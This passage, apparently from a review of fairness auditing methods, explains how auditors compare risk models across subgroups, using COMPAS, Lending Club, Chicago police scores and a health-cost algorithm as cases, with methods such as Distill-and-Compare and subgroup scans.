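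*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out that the disagreements are also not enough to choose the model with the lower error rate in its worst-served group. Suppose the deployed model's error rate is 5 points higher than the reference model's in group A and 5 points lower in group B. If the errors that both models make are mostly in group B, then group B is the worst-served group under either model, and the deployed model is the better choice. If those shared errors are mostly in group A, the reference model is the better choice.

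### COMPAS against a count of prior offences

Chouldechova and G'Sell tried their method on the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute, using the 6,150 defendants recorded as Black or white. They compared COMPAS with a count of each defendant's prior offences, reasoning that judges could have based their estimates of risk on that count before COMPAS existed. They labelled defendants high-risk if they had a COMPAS score of 5 or more, and used a cut-off of 2 for prior offences because it labelled roughly the same share of people high-risk.

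| | Prior offences | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high-risk | 42% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| True negative rate | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate | 0.56 | 0.55 |

(The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.)

COMPAS is slightly better on most of these measures. Chouldechova and G'Sell found that the two models disagree on 32% of cases, or nearly 2,000 people, which is too many for COMPAS to be mostly repackaging criminal history. The accuracy formula implies that COMPAS, with its two-point advantage, was right in about 53% of these disagreements, not much better than chance.

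They then searched for subgroups in which the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants differed between the models. They considered sex, age category, the degree of the charge and three counts of juvenile offences, and found seven subgroups, defined by sex, age and charge. Among young men, the gap was large under COMPAS and almost zero under the prior count, which could not be seen from the overall difference between the models.

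Chouldechova and G'Sell acknowledge that part of the variation between subgroups comes from different rates of reoffending. But those rates can't explain why two models differ within the same subgroup, since both are applied to the same people.

This doesn't mean that judges should have used the prior count for young men. Young men have had less time to acquire a record, so the count may have labelled few of them high-risk, whatever their race. In that case, its gap would be small, but it would also miss many who did reoffend. Chouldechova and G'Sell compared only false positive rates within the subgroups, so we can't rule this out from their experiment. The 998 surplus recidivists in ProPublica's file matter less, because they affect the accuracy figures and the disagreement rate but not the false positive rates.

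### How the search works

The search builds a tree by splitting the audit data again and again, a technique that statisticians call recursive partitioning:

1. Put all the relevant cases in one group. For false positive rates, these are the people who did not reoffend.
2. For each candidate variable, test whether Δ is the same at every level of that variable (for men and women, say). Choose the variable with the smallest p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much variation if Δ were really constant.
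3. Divide the levels of that variable into two sets, choosing the division that lets the statistical model fit the data best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each set. Stop when another split would leave too few people in a subgroup, or when no p-value is small enough after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.
5. Merge subgroups again if their values of Δ differ too little to matter in practice. With enough data, even a trivial difference passes the test.

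Step 2 uses a score test. The auditor fits the model once, assuming Δ is constant, and calculates how strongly each person's data would pull the estimate of Δ up or down. If the assumption is correct, the pulls should roughly cancel at each level of an attribute such as sex. If men's data mostly pull the estimate up and women's data mostly pull it down, Δ probably differs by sex.

The test squares the total pull at each level, divides it by the number of people at that level, and adds up the results. If nothing really varies across the K levels, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, which gives the p-value. The search is fast because the auditor doesn't have to refit the model for every possible split.

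The auditor doesn't need access to the internals of either model. The models may use different inputs, and those inputs need not include the variables that define the subgroups.

Chouldechova and G'Sell also ran a hypothetical lending example on US census data, counting people with incomes above $50,000 as creditworthy. The first model used sex, age, type of employer and years of education, and the second added race and marital status. Adding these sensitive attributes raised acceptance rates for both men and women overall. Among married people with more than a high school education, the gap between men's and women's rates shrank, and in some of these groups women's rate exceeded men's. The gap also shrank among unmarried people with a college education, but mainly because the second model accepted far fewer of the men. Δ alone would not have distinguished these two cases, so an auditor should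 also look at the underlying acceptance rates.

### False alarms and missed groups

The COMPAS search tested only six variables at a time. Audits of intersectional groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity and nationality, can require far more tests. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If the model treated all these groups alike and an auditor tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 130 would test positive for bias by chance. A Bonferroni correction removes most of these false alarms by lowering the p-value threshold for each group to about 0.00002, but it also makes real bias in small groups very hard to detect.

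Testing a subgroup on the same data that drew attention to it is also risky, because the most extreme of many clusters will look extreme even if nothing is wrong. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem in an audit covering more than 250,000 students. The Dutch education agency had used their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to score the risk that they were receiving grants improperly.

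The audit tool groups students into clusters without any data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on one part of the data and tested them on another, with a Bonferroni correction. In their trials, this combination stopped the tool from reporting bias where there was none. The worst-affected cluster in the real data had more vocational students and more students living near their parents. This was consistent with separate national statistics showing that the scoring had disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

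Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, build the correction into the search. In their Conditional Bias Scan, the auditor first chooses a fairness metric. A statistical model then estimates what the prediction for each member of a protected group would have been if the deployed model treated them like comparable people outside the group. Next, the scan searches for the subgroup, defined by a combination of attributes, whose actual predictions depart furthest from those estimates. Finally, a permutation test compares that subgroup's score with the highest scores found by running the same search on many shuffled datasets that contain no real bias. The comparison therefore accounts for high scores that the search would find by chance.

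The scan can cover so many combinations because a mathematical property of its score lets it find the best subset of an attribute's values without checking every subset. For an attribute with ten values, it checks only ten of the more than a thousand possible subsets. It improves one attribute at a time, and restarts from random points in case it gets stuck on a subgroup that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

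On the COMPAS data, the scan picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the false positive rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for others. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, it was 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others, so the gap among men was only about three points wider.

The scan examines a single model, so it can't show whether a different model would have avoided the gap. It can also flag a difference in base rates as bias. When Boxer and colleagues raised a subgroup's base rate in simulated data and kept the predictions well calibrated, scans based on error rates still flagged the subgroup, while scans based on calibration did not. This reflects the known conflict between error-rate and calibration metrics.

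Other methods bound the error in every subgroup's estimate. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, resample the audit data to calculate lower bounds on disparity that hold for all the subgroups at once. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a disparity is larger than a tolerance set in advance, rather than zero. They distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious mistake, from early screening, where missing a problem is more serious. To certify violations in several non-overlapping subgroups, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. This is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false flag.

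Both methods deal with one model, but an auditor could adapt them to two by giving each repayer a value of 1 if only the deployed model refuses, −1 if only the reference refuses, and 0 if the two agree. The average value in any subgroup is then d − r.

Stricter tests miss more real biases, especially those against small groups. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses a tree search based on the same kind of statistics as the 2017 method to look for subgroups in which a single model performs badly. In simulations, it raised false alarms about 5% of the time or less. An existing tool for the same task, SliceLine, found nothing at its default setting in the main simulations, and at a more sensitive setting it raised a false alarm in 94% of samples of 100 people. The better of FairTree's two versions detected a real bias against a group of 50 people in a sample of 500 only 32% of the time, compared with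 91% for a group of 100.

FairTree could also attribute a problem to the wrong variable. In one simulation, a scoring system penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree's better version always detected a problem, but it identified the topic as the cause only 66% of the time.

When an audit finds no significant gap, the group may therefore just have been too small to reveal one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran audits on synthetic medical data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics. The size of the gap for a characteristic correlated at 0.56 with how often that characteristic produced a significant result. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could have detected. An auditor who finds nothing should report the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

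Relaxing the standard for small groups is a poor solution. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an influential definition of subgroup fairness that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. At a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

They suggest making the burden of proof explicit. An "optimist" calls the model fair unless the data show that it falls below a set standard for at least one group. A "pessimist" calls it fair only if the data show that it exceeds the standard for every group. When groups are very small, the optimist will pass almost every model and the pessimist will pass almost none.

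### Later ways of locating where models differ

Much of the later work on subgroups, including FairTree and the Conditional Bias Scan, audits one model at a time. Other research still compares two models, but usually by their errors or predictions rather than by the gap between groups.

In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) search for a subgroup, described by simple rules, in which two populations or two models differ most. The search favours larger subgroups and penalises those in which people's other characteristics still affect the outcome. Using the same census data as Chouldechova and G'Sell, they compared logistic regression, a simple linear method, with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Among people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, the linear model was wrong 20% of the time and the boosted one 3%. By the accuracy formula,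 the two models must have disagreed about at least 17% of that subgroup. Xu and Vreeken regard such subgroups as hypotheses that need confirmation from other data or from experts.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes the regions where two models' predictions differ, using as few rules as possible with little overlap between them. An auditor can use these rules to decide where to look, but they don't include outcomes, so they provide D for each region but not c. Text may have no ready-made attributes such as age or sex, but *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds the kinds of passage on which one language model does better than another.

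In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) use a language model to describe in words how two classifiers differ. They built pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by no more than 5 points but whose outputs differed on 15% to 30% of cases. To check a description, they gave it to a second language model along with one classifier's outputs, and had it predict the other's. For decision trees that differed on 20% to 25% of cases, its predictions were right up to 80% of the time. Always copying the first classifier's output would have been right on 75% to 80% of cases, so this was a small improvement at best. The second model's accuracy rose to 90% when the description also drew on the structure of the trees, which an outside auditor often can't see.

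## Reproducing a hidden score and comparing it with outcomes

An outside auditor who can't see a model's structure can sometimes approximate it from the model's past scores. In 2018, Tan and colleagues introduced an audit method based on this idea, called Distill-and-Compare. The auditor fits one readable model, the mimic model, to the scores that the deployed model gave people, and another, the outcome model, to what later happened to the same people. The outcome model serves as the reference. If the mimic model adds more risk for members of group A than the outcome model does, the deployed model may be overestimating their risk.

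Distill-and-Compare is meant for auditors who can't run the deployed model. Many other audits hide or alter one feature, such as race, and measure how the predictions change. This requires retraining the model or sending it new cases, and companies that sell risk scores often allow neither. Their scores may still become public, as the COMPAS scores did through ProPublica's Broward County file. Distill-and-Compare needs only a file of people's scores, some of their features and what happened to them later. The people in the file can differ from those in the company's training data, and the file can lack some of the features the deployed model uses, although missing features make the results harder to interpret.

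A year earlier, Chouldechova and G'Sell had searched for groups of people in which two models' error rates differed. Distill-and-Compare instead shows how two models' predictions vary across the whole range of each feature.

### Building the two models

Distillation began as a way to compress large models. Engineers ran many cases through a large "teacher" model and trained a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. Tan and colleagues treat the recorded scores as the outputs of a teacher. They fit the mimic model by making its average squared error as small as possible:

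(1/T) × Σ (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²

Here T is the number of people, S(x) is the recorded score of a person with features x, and Ŝ(x) is the mimic model's estimate of that score. The outcome model estimates the probability of the outcome, such as a default or a new arrest, from the same features of the same people, without using the scores.

Both are generalized additive models, which means that each prediction is a sum of separate contributions:

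prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(race) + h₃(prior offences) + …

Each h is a curve that gives the amount a feature adds or subtracts at each of its values. Tan and colleagues chose iGAM, a type of model that builds these curves from many small decision trees and can include extra terms for pairs of features. The curves can bend or jump to fit the data, and an auditor can still plot and read each one.

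The auditor subtracts one model's curve from the other's, so both models have to belong to the same class. If the mimic model adds 0.5 at age 25 and the outcome model adds 0.2, the difference is 0.3, which means the scores assign more risk to being 25 than the outcomes support. There is no obvious way to make this comparison with two neural networks, two random forests or even two decision trees. Using the same class also prevents one kind of false alarm. If the mimic model could fit only straight lines and the outcome model could fit curves, the two would differ even where the scores matched the outcomes perfectly.

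Subtraction also requires a common scale. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, while the outcome is yes or no. The outcome model works in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome. Before fitting the mimic model, the auditor therefore checks whether the log-odds of the outcome rise in a straight line with the score. They did for COMPAS, but for a score used by the Chicago police they barely rose until about 350 and then climbed steeply. The developers may have stretched the top of the scale to separate the people at highest risk, or the population may have changed since they trained the model. In such cases, Tan and colleagues leave the outcomes unchanged, fit a rising curve that converts each score to the log-odds scale, and train the mimic model on the converted scores.

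Because of this calibration, the method can detect only that scores are too high for some people relative to others. If a lender's scores were twice the actual default rate for everyone, the converted scores would match the outcomes on average and the audit would find nothing wrong.

The last step is to attach a confidence interval to each difference. Tan and colleagues hold out 15% of the data for testing, divide the rest into training and validation sets several times, and then repeat the whole procedure with new test sets. Each division produces a mimic model and an outcome model, and the variation between repetitions gives the variances in the formula

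difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 × Cov(mimic, outcome))

The covariance term accounts for fitting both models to the same sample, since random variation in that sample may shift both curves in the same direction. The estimated variance tends to be too large, which makes false alarms less likely. But each interval covers only one of the many points on a curve, so an isolated gap may be due to chance.

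An invented result for the lender shows how to read the output. The figures are contributions to the log-odds of default.

| | Mimic model | Outcome model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Group B | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The gap between the groups is 0.6 in the mimic model and 0.2 in the outcome model. The difference, 0.4, has the same structure as the difference in disparity, Δ, but is in log-odds and holds the other recorded features fixed. If the outcome model gives one applicant from each group a 30% chance of default, and the models agree about everything else, the lender's scores imply a chance of about 34% for the applicant from group A and about 26% for the one from group B.

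### Why race belongs in both models

Tan and colleagues include race and gender in both models, even though a lender may be forbidden to use race. A model trained on biased records can reproduce the bias without using race, because features such as income and education are correlated with race. Removing race spreads the bias across those features, where it is harder to find and correct. They think leaving race out mainly helps the model's owners claim, incorrectly, that the model is unbiased.

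They read a flat race curve in the mimic model as a sign that the deployed model didn't use race, and as evidence about whether its scores are racially biased. The second reading needs more care, because the curve shows only the difference that remains after accounting for the other features. Suppose the lender marks down certain postcodes where most people belong to group A. If the file includes postcodes, the mimic model can attribute the whole penalty to them, leaving its group curve flat. The penalty will appear in the group curve if the file doesn't include postcodes.

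The auditor should therefore also look at the curves for features that stand in for group membership, and at the plain difference in average scores between groups. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares groups' average scores, either overall or among people with the same outcome, when an auditor can see scores but not the model. Comparing averages would detect the effect of the postcode penalty, but it wouldn't show that postcodes were the reason for the difference.

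### Checks against known formulas

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly or fully knew. One was a rule for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop is a suspicious object, 1 point for signs of criminal activity and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. They used the rule to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and fitted a mimic model with all 40 features in the data. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since the rule is itself additive and the data included every feature it uses.

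The Chicago score was a more realistic test. The city's police used it to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. They said it used only eight of the 16 features in the published data. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16, and its curves varied for those eight and were flat for the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did use the other eight, so the police had left out information that would have helped to predict shootings.

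Both tests check only the mimic model, which is half of the method. Neither score had a known bias for the comparison to find. A more direct check would plant a known bias, as researchers did for a different kind of audit in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026). They added hidden flaws to models that make medical predictions and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit them. GPT-6 Astra could submit any inputs and get back the model's log-odds, but in the main condition it had no access to the model's weights or files. Before starting, the researchers checked that flawed and clean models returned answers in the same form, so that the format couldn't reveal a flaw.

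The same idea would work for Distill-and-Compare. Someone could add a fixed penalty for one group to an otherwise accurate score and check whether the gap between the two curves was the right size.

### What the curves showed for COMPAS and Lending Club

For COMPAS, the two curves for the number of prior offences are very similar, and their confidence intervals overlap over most of the range. This makes Tan and colleagues more confident in the mimic model, and so in the differences they found elsewhere.

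The mimic model adds more risk for Black defendants than the outcome model does, and less for white defendants. The outcomes are arrests, which may reflect discrimination. Gender has opposite effects in the two models. Relative to the outcomes, the scores are too high for women and too low for men. The age curves nearly match between 20 and 70 but diverge below and above that range. At 18 and 19, the mimic model predicts low risk, while the outcome model appears to give the youngest defendants the highest risk of any age group.

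None of these gaps has to mean that COMPAS is biased, and Tan and colleagues offer four other kinds of explanation:

- The data may include too few people of some kinds, either in the audit file or in the set that the company used for training. Only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, 0.5% were over 70 and 19% were women. In a file of fewer than 7,000 people, that leaves about 200 of the youngest and 35 of the oldest.
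- The developers may have kept the score simple on purpose where outcomes are erratic. The outcome curve has very wide intervals above 70.
- COMPAS may have a different form from the additive models. Being very young interacted strongly with gender, the degree of the charge and length of stay. A score that can't represent such interactions might assign low risk to all very young defendants to make up for it.
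- COMPAS may use features that are missing from the file and interact with those in it.

The researchers could not tell which explanation was right for any particular gap without further investigation, but the curves showed them places to look that they wouldn't have known to check.

Lending Club, which arranged loans between individuals, published its grades along with data on the loans. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 whose terms had ended. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed the same interaction between mortgages and year, but much more weakly. Lending Club may have updated its model cautiously and lagged behind events. The effect would also be weak if its model gave little weight to mortgages. To distinguish between these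 explanations, an auditor could check whether the scores caught up a year or two later, as they would if updating were slow.

According to Gallagher (2017), in *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias*, the first version of the study also found that Lending Club's model probably ignored applicants' income and the purpose of the loan. Ignoring income made some sense, since applicants reported it themselves and could lie. The purpose was more useful for judging risk, because loans to small businesses were much riskier than loans for weddings.

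### A test for missing features

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for the last of their four explanations. Suppose the lender's model uses applicants' bank balances, but the audit file omits them. For applicants with very low balances, the mimic model will tend to underestimate the score, and the outcome model will tend to underestimate the risk of default. Both models will make their larger errors about the same people, so a positive correlation between the errors suggests that the file lacks a feature that the deployed model uses and that helps predict the outcome.

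The table gives the results for all four scores and shows how well the two models fitted. The mimic error is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the mimic model's estimate and the real score. The AUC measures how well the outcome model ranks people by risk.

| Score | Mimic error | Range of scores | Outcome model's AUC | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
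| COMPAS | 2.01 | 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2.60 | 2–36 | 0.69 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police | 17.2 | 0–500 | 0.95 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0.00 | 0–5 | 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

These are Pearson correlations. Two rank-based measures gave similar results, though their intervals for Chicago lay just above zero. Only COMPAS shows clear signs of a missing feature. The missing features could still be important even though the correlation for COMPAS is small, because whether a particular person is rearrested depends heavily on chance. Much of the outcome model's error would therefore remain whatever the file contained, which weakens the correlation.

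A result near zero doesn't rule out a missing feature that affects the score but not the outcome, because the outcome model makes no extra errors without it. In an audit for bias, this may be the most important kind of feature to find. If the lender marked down applicants for something irrelevant to repayment, for example, the result would still be near zero. The mimic model's error would be a better warning, since it rises whenever the file lacks something the score depends on.

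The test can also raise a false alarm if both additive models miss the same interaction between recorded features, because their errors will then be correlated even if the file is complete. Missed interactions are unlikely to fully explain the correlation for COMPAS. Tan and colleagues also fitted a random forest, which can represent complicated interactions, and its error was 2.02, no better than the additive model's.

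### How much the COMPAS results can bear

An error of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 is large. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 2.9, so the mimic model would account for only about half of the variation in scores. Its error is 22% of the width of the scale, compared with 8% for Lending Club and 3% for Chicago.

More data would hardly have helped. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people in ProPublica's data who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, which aren't needed to train a mimic model. Adding these people reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. They concluded that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size.

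According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the general COMPAS score combines a defendant's age and age at first arrest with 26 questionnaire items. Even after adding court records on probation, the researchers could calculate only four of the 26. They were missing data for the other 22, which concern work, education and drug use. The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected to descriptions of the score as having 137 inputs, because most of the items assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score.

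Rudin and colleagues thought that Tan and colleagues had probably chosen the right form of model, but they called the analysis "not valid" because of the unmeasured features. If age is correlated with answers missing from the file, the mimic model will use age as a substitute for them, and its age curve may be very different from the one in COMPAS.

The objection is right about the mimic model on its own, but it has less force against the comparison. A simplified linear example shows why. Let a be the direct effect of race on the score, and b the effect of unemployment, which the file doesn't record. Let c be the difference in unemployment between Black and white defendants who are alike on the recorded features. Write a′ and b′ for the corresponding effects on the outcome. Then

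race gap in the mimic model = a + b × c

race gap in the outcome model = a′ + b′ × c

difference = (a − a′) + (b − b′) × c

Suppose race has no direct effect on the score or the outcome, so a and a′ are zero, and that b is 1 and c is 0.5. The mimic model then shows a race gap of 0.5, and an auditor who mistook the mimic model for the COMPAS formula would wrongly conclude that the formula uses race. If unemployment affects rearrest as strongly as it affects the score, b′ is also 1 and the difference is zero, because the missing feature distorts both curves equally. If b′ is only 0.4, the difference is 0.3, because the score gives unemployment more weight than the outcomes justify, which disadvantages Black defendants more.

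That 0.3 would help an auditor determine whether the scores disadvantage Black defendants, but not how to correct the formula, because the problem is the weight on unemployment. The COMPAS race finding can support a claim that scores were too high for Black defendants relative to later arrests, given the recorded features, but it can't show how COMPAS calculates them.

The finding about very young defendants is weaker, because Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age in another way and got the opposite result. According to the company's guide for practitioners, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower the score. The lowest scores at any given age should therefore belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors, and should depend only on age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the unrounded scores against age and found a clear lower edge, which falls by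 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. On this reconstruction, COMPAS adds the most risk for age to the scores of the youngest defendants, whereas the mimic model showed low risk at 18 and 19.

Their method has its own untestable assumption, that the people along the lower edge have no risk factors among the unseen answers. The bend in the edge also contradicts the guide's formula, in which the score falls linearly with age. The company replied that the formula was an "informal" description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker took this reply as a sign that their reconstruction of age might be right (*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, 2020).

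The ages in ProPublica's file are also unreliable. Barenstein found that ProPublica calculated them as of April 2016, although the last defendants in the data received their scores in December 2014. Anyone listed as 18 was therefore still a minor when scored. If Tan and colleagues used these ages, their result for 18- and 19-year-olds describes a small and unusual group, most of whom were under 18 when scored. The error affects both curves, so it doesn't explain the gap by itself, but it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the gap.

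The file's 998 surplus recidivists raise the outcome model's baseline, but they would leave its curves unchanged if they resembled the other recidivists, and they nearly do. Before any adjustment for other features, the gap between Black and white defendants in the log-odds of rearrest is 0.49 with the surplus people and 0.55 without them. Removing them would therefore slightly narrow the difference between the two race curves.

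Rudin and colleagues also disagreed with ProPublica about race, concluding that COMPAS depends on it at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. Part of their case is that Black defendants in Broward County were younger when assessed, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. A rule that predicted rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, would have a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The age difference helps explain the gap in error rates that ProPublica reported, but not the gap between the race curves in Distill-and-Compare, because both models there already include a flexible curve for age.

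Their other evidence is a prediction test, in which they subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race to a linear model reduced the error only from 0.572 to 0.562, and more flexible models improved about as little. But a small improvement in prediction is compatible with a sizeable gap between groups. With two groups of equal size, ignoring a gap of g between them adds g²/4 to the average squared error. Here the squared error differs by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011, which gives a gap of roughly 0.21. On their age curve, that equals the effect of being nearly four years younger, for anyone under 33. The gap might come entirely from the 22 unseen answers, so it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, but the test doesn't rule out Tan and colleagues' finding about race either.

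The gaps between the mimic model and the outcome model may also depend on the fitting algorithm. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), three additive models predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data with similar accuracy but differed widely in how they related the features to reoffending. Fitting the mimic and outcome models with the same algorithm helps, but the algorithm may still create a gap by smoothing a ten-point score differently from a noisy yes-or-no outcome. An auditor can refit both models with a second algorithm and see which gaps remain. Rudin and colleagues also point to an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race. In an audit, this range would show how much of a race gap comes from the choice of mimic model.

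## When the recorded outcome is the wrong standard

An outcome model, such as the one in Distill-and-Compare, can be a reliable reference only if the records it was trained on are reliable. Those records may measure something other than what the decision should depend on. They may measure the right thing but miss more of it in one group than in another. They may also cover only some people. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

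Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems. Barocas and colleagues also warn that the standard check of testing a model on cases held back from the same sample doesn't reveal bias in the sample itself.

### Health costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The extra care includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex needs, so patients benefit from a high score.

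Most outside auditors see only a model's scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had the model's inputs, the label its makers had trained it on, and the patients' later medical records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

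Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier clinical research, they calculated that the difference in blood pressure implied 7.6% higher mortality and the difference in blood sugar implied 30% higher mortality.

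The cause was the target label. The manufacturer had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' behaviour and distrust of the health system.

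Cost was a conventional choice of label. One aim of these programs is to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted costs.

To estimate how many Black patients the program was missing, the researchers simulated swapping a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients near the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

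### What a reference trained on costs would have found

An auditor who accepted costs as the standard would have cleared the model. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore close to calibrated for costs in both groups.

Comparison with a second cost model would not have helped detect the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues built such a model as one of three, all trained in the same way on two thirds of their data, without race, and tested on the remaining third. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model, the table shows what share of each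 outcome they accounted for and how many of them were Black.

| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients made up 17.7% of the deployed model's top 3%. With the new cost model as the reference, the deployed model would have appeared to favour Black patients by three to four percentage points. With the model of chronic conditions as the reference, its share of Black patients was nine points too low. (The comparison is approximate because the 17.7% comes from the whole sample.) The two reference models had the same inputs, training method and patients, so the change of label alone reversed the result.

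The share of Black patients nearly doubled from one model to another, but comparing the models' accuracy would have given little warning of this. Each of the three models predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, and the share of any given outcome that they captured differed by less than five percentage points.

The 26.7% is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can achieve. The simulation that produced the 46.5% swapped patients according to their actual illnesses, information that no model has in advance.

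Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and costs, and left the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

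The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. It depends partly on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the real gap in health is larger than the measured one, and correcting the label would strengthen the finding. A harder objection is that the sickest patients may not benefit most from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume they do, and that finding out who benefits would require estimating the program's effect on each patient.

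Adding inputs to a reference doesn't repair a bad label, and can make its effects worse. Suppose people who live far from a clinic visit it less often. Distance then helps predict costs, but a model that uses it will give lower scores to distant patients than to equally ill patients nearby. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs in the health-care case affects which patients a biased label leaves out.

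An auditor may be able to compare candidate labels with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model learns each group's labels, on the same three outcomes. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. But an auditor can only use this kind of test to choose among labels that somebody has already collected.

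### Arrests as a record of crime

The Broward County file records arrests, which are only a stand-in for crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) distinguishes two reasons why arrest rates might differ by race: the groups may commit crimes at different rates, or the police may enforce the law differently. Most arrests are for lower-level offences, and according to the study, there is reason to think that the chance of arrest for the same lower-level offence depends on race.

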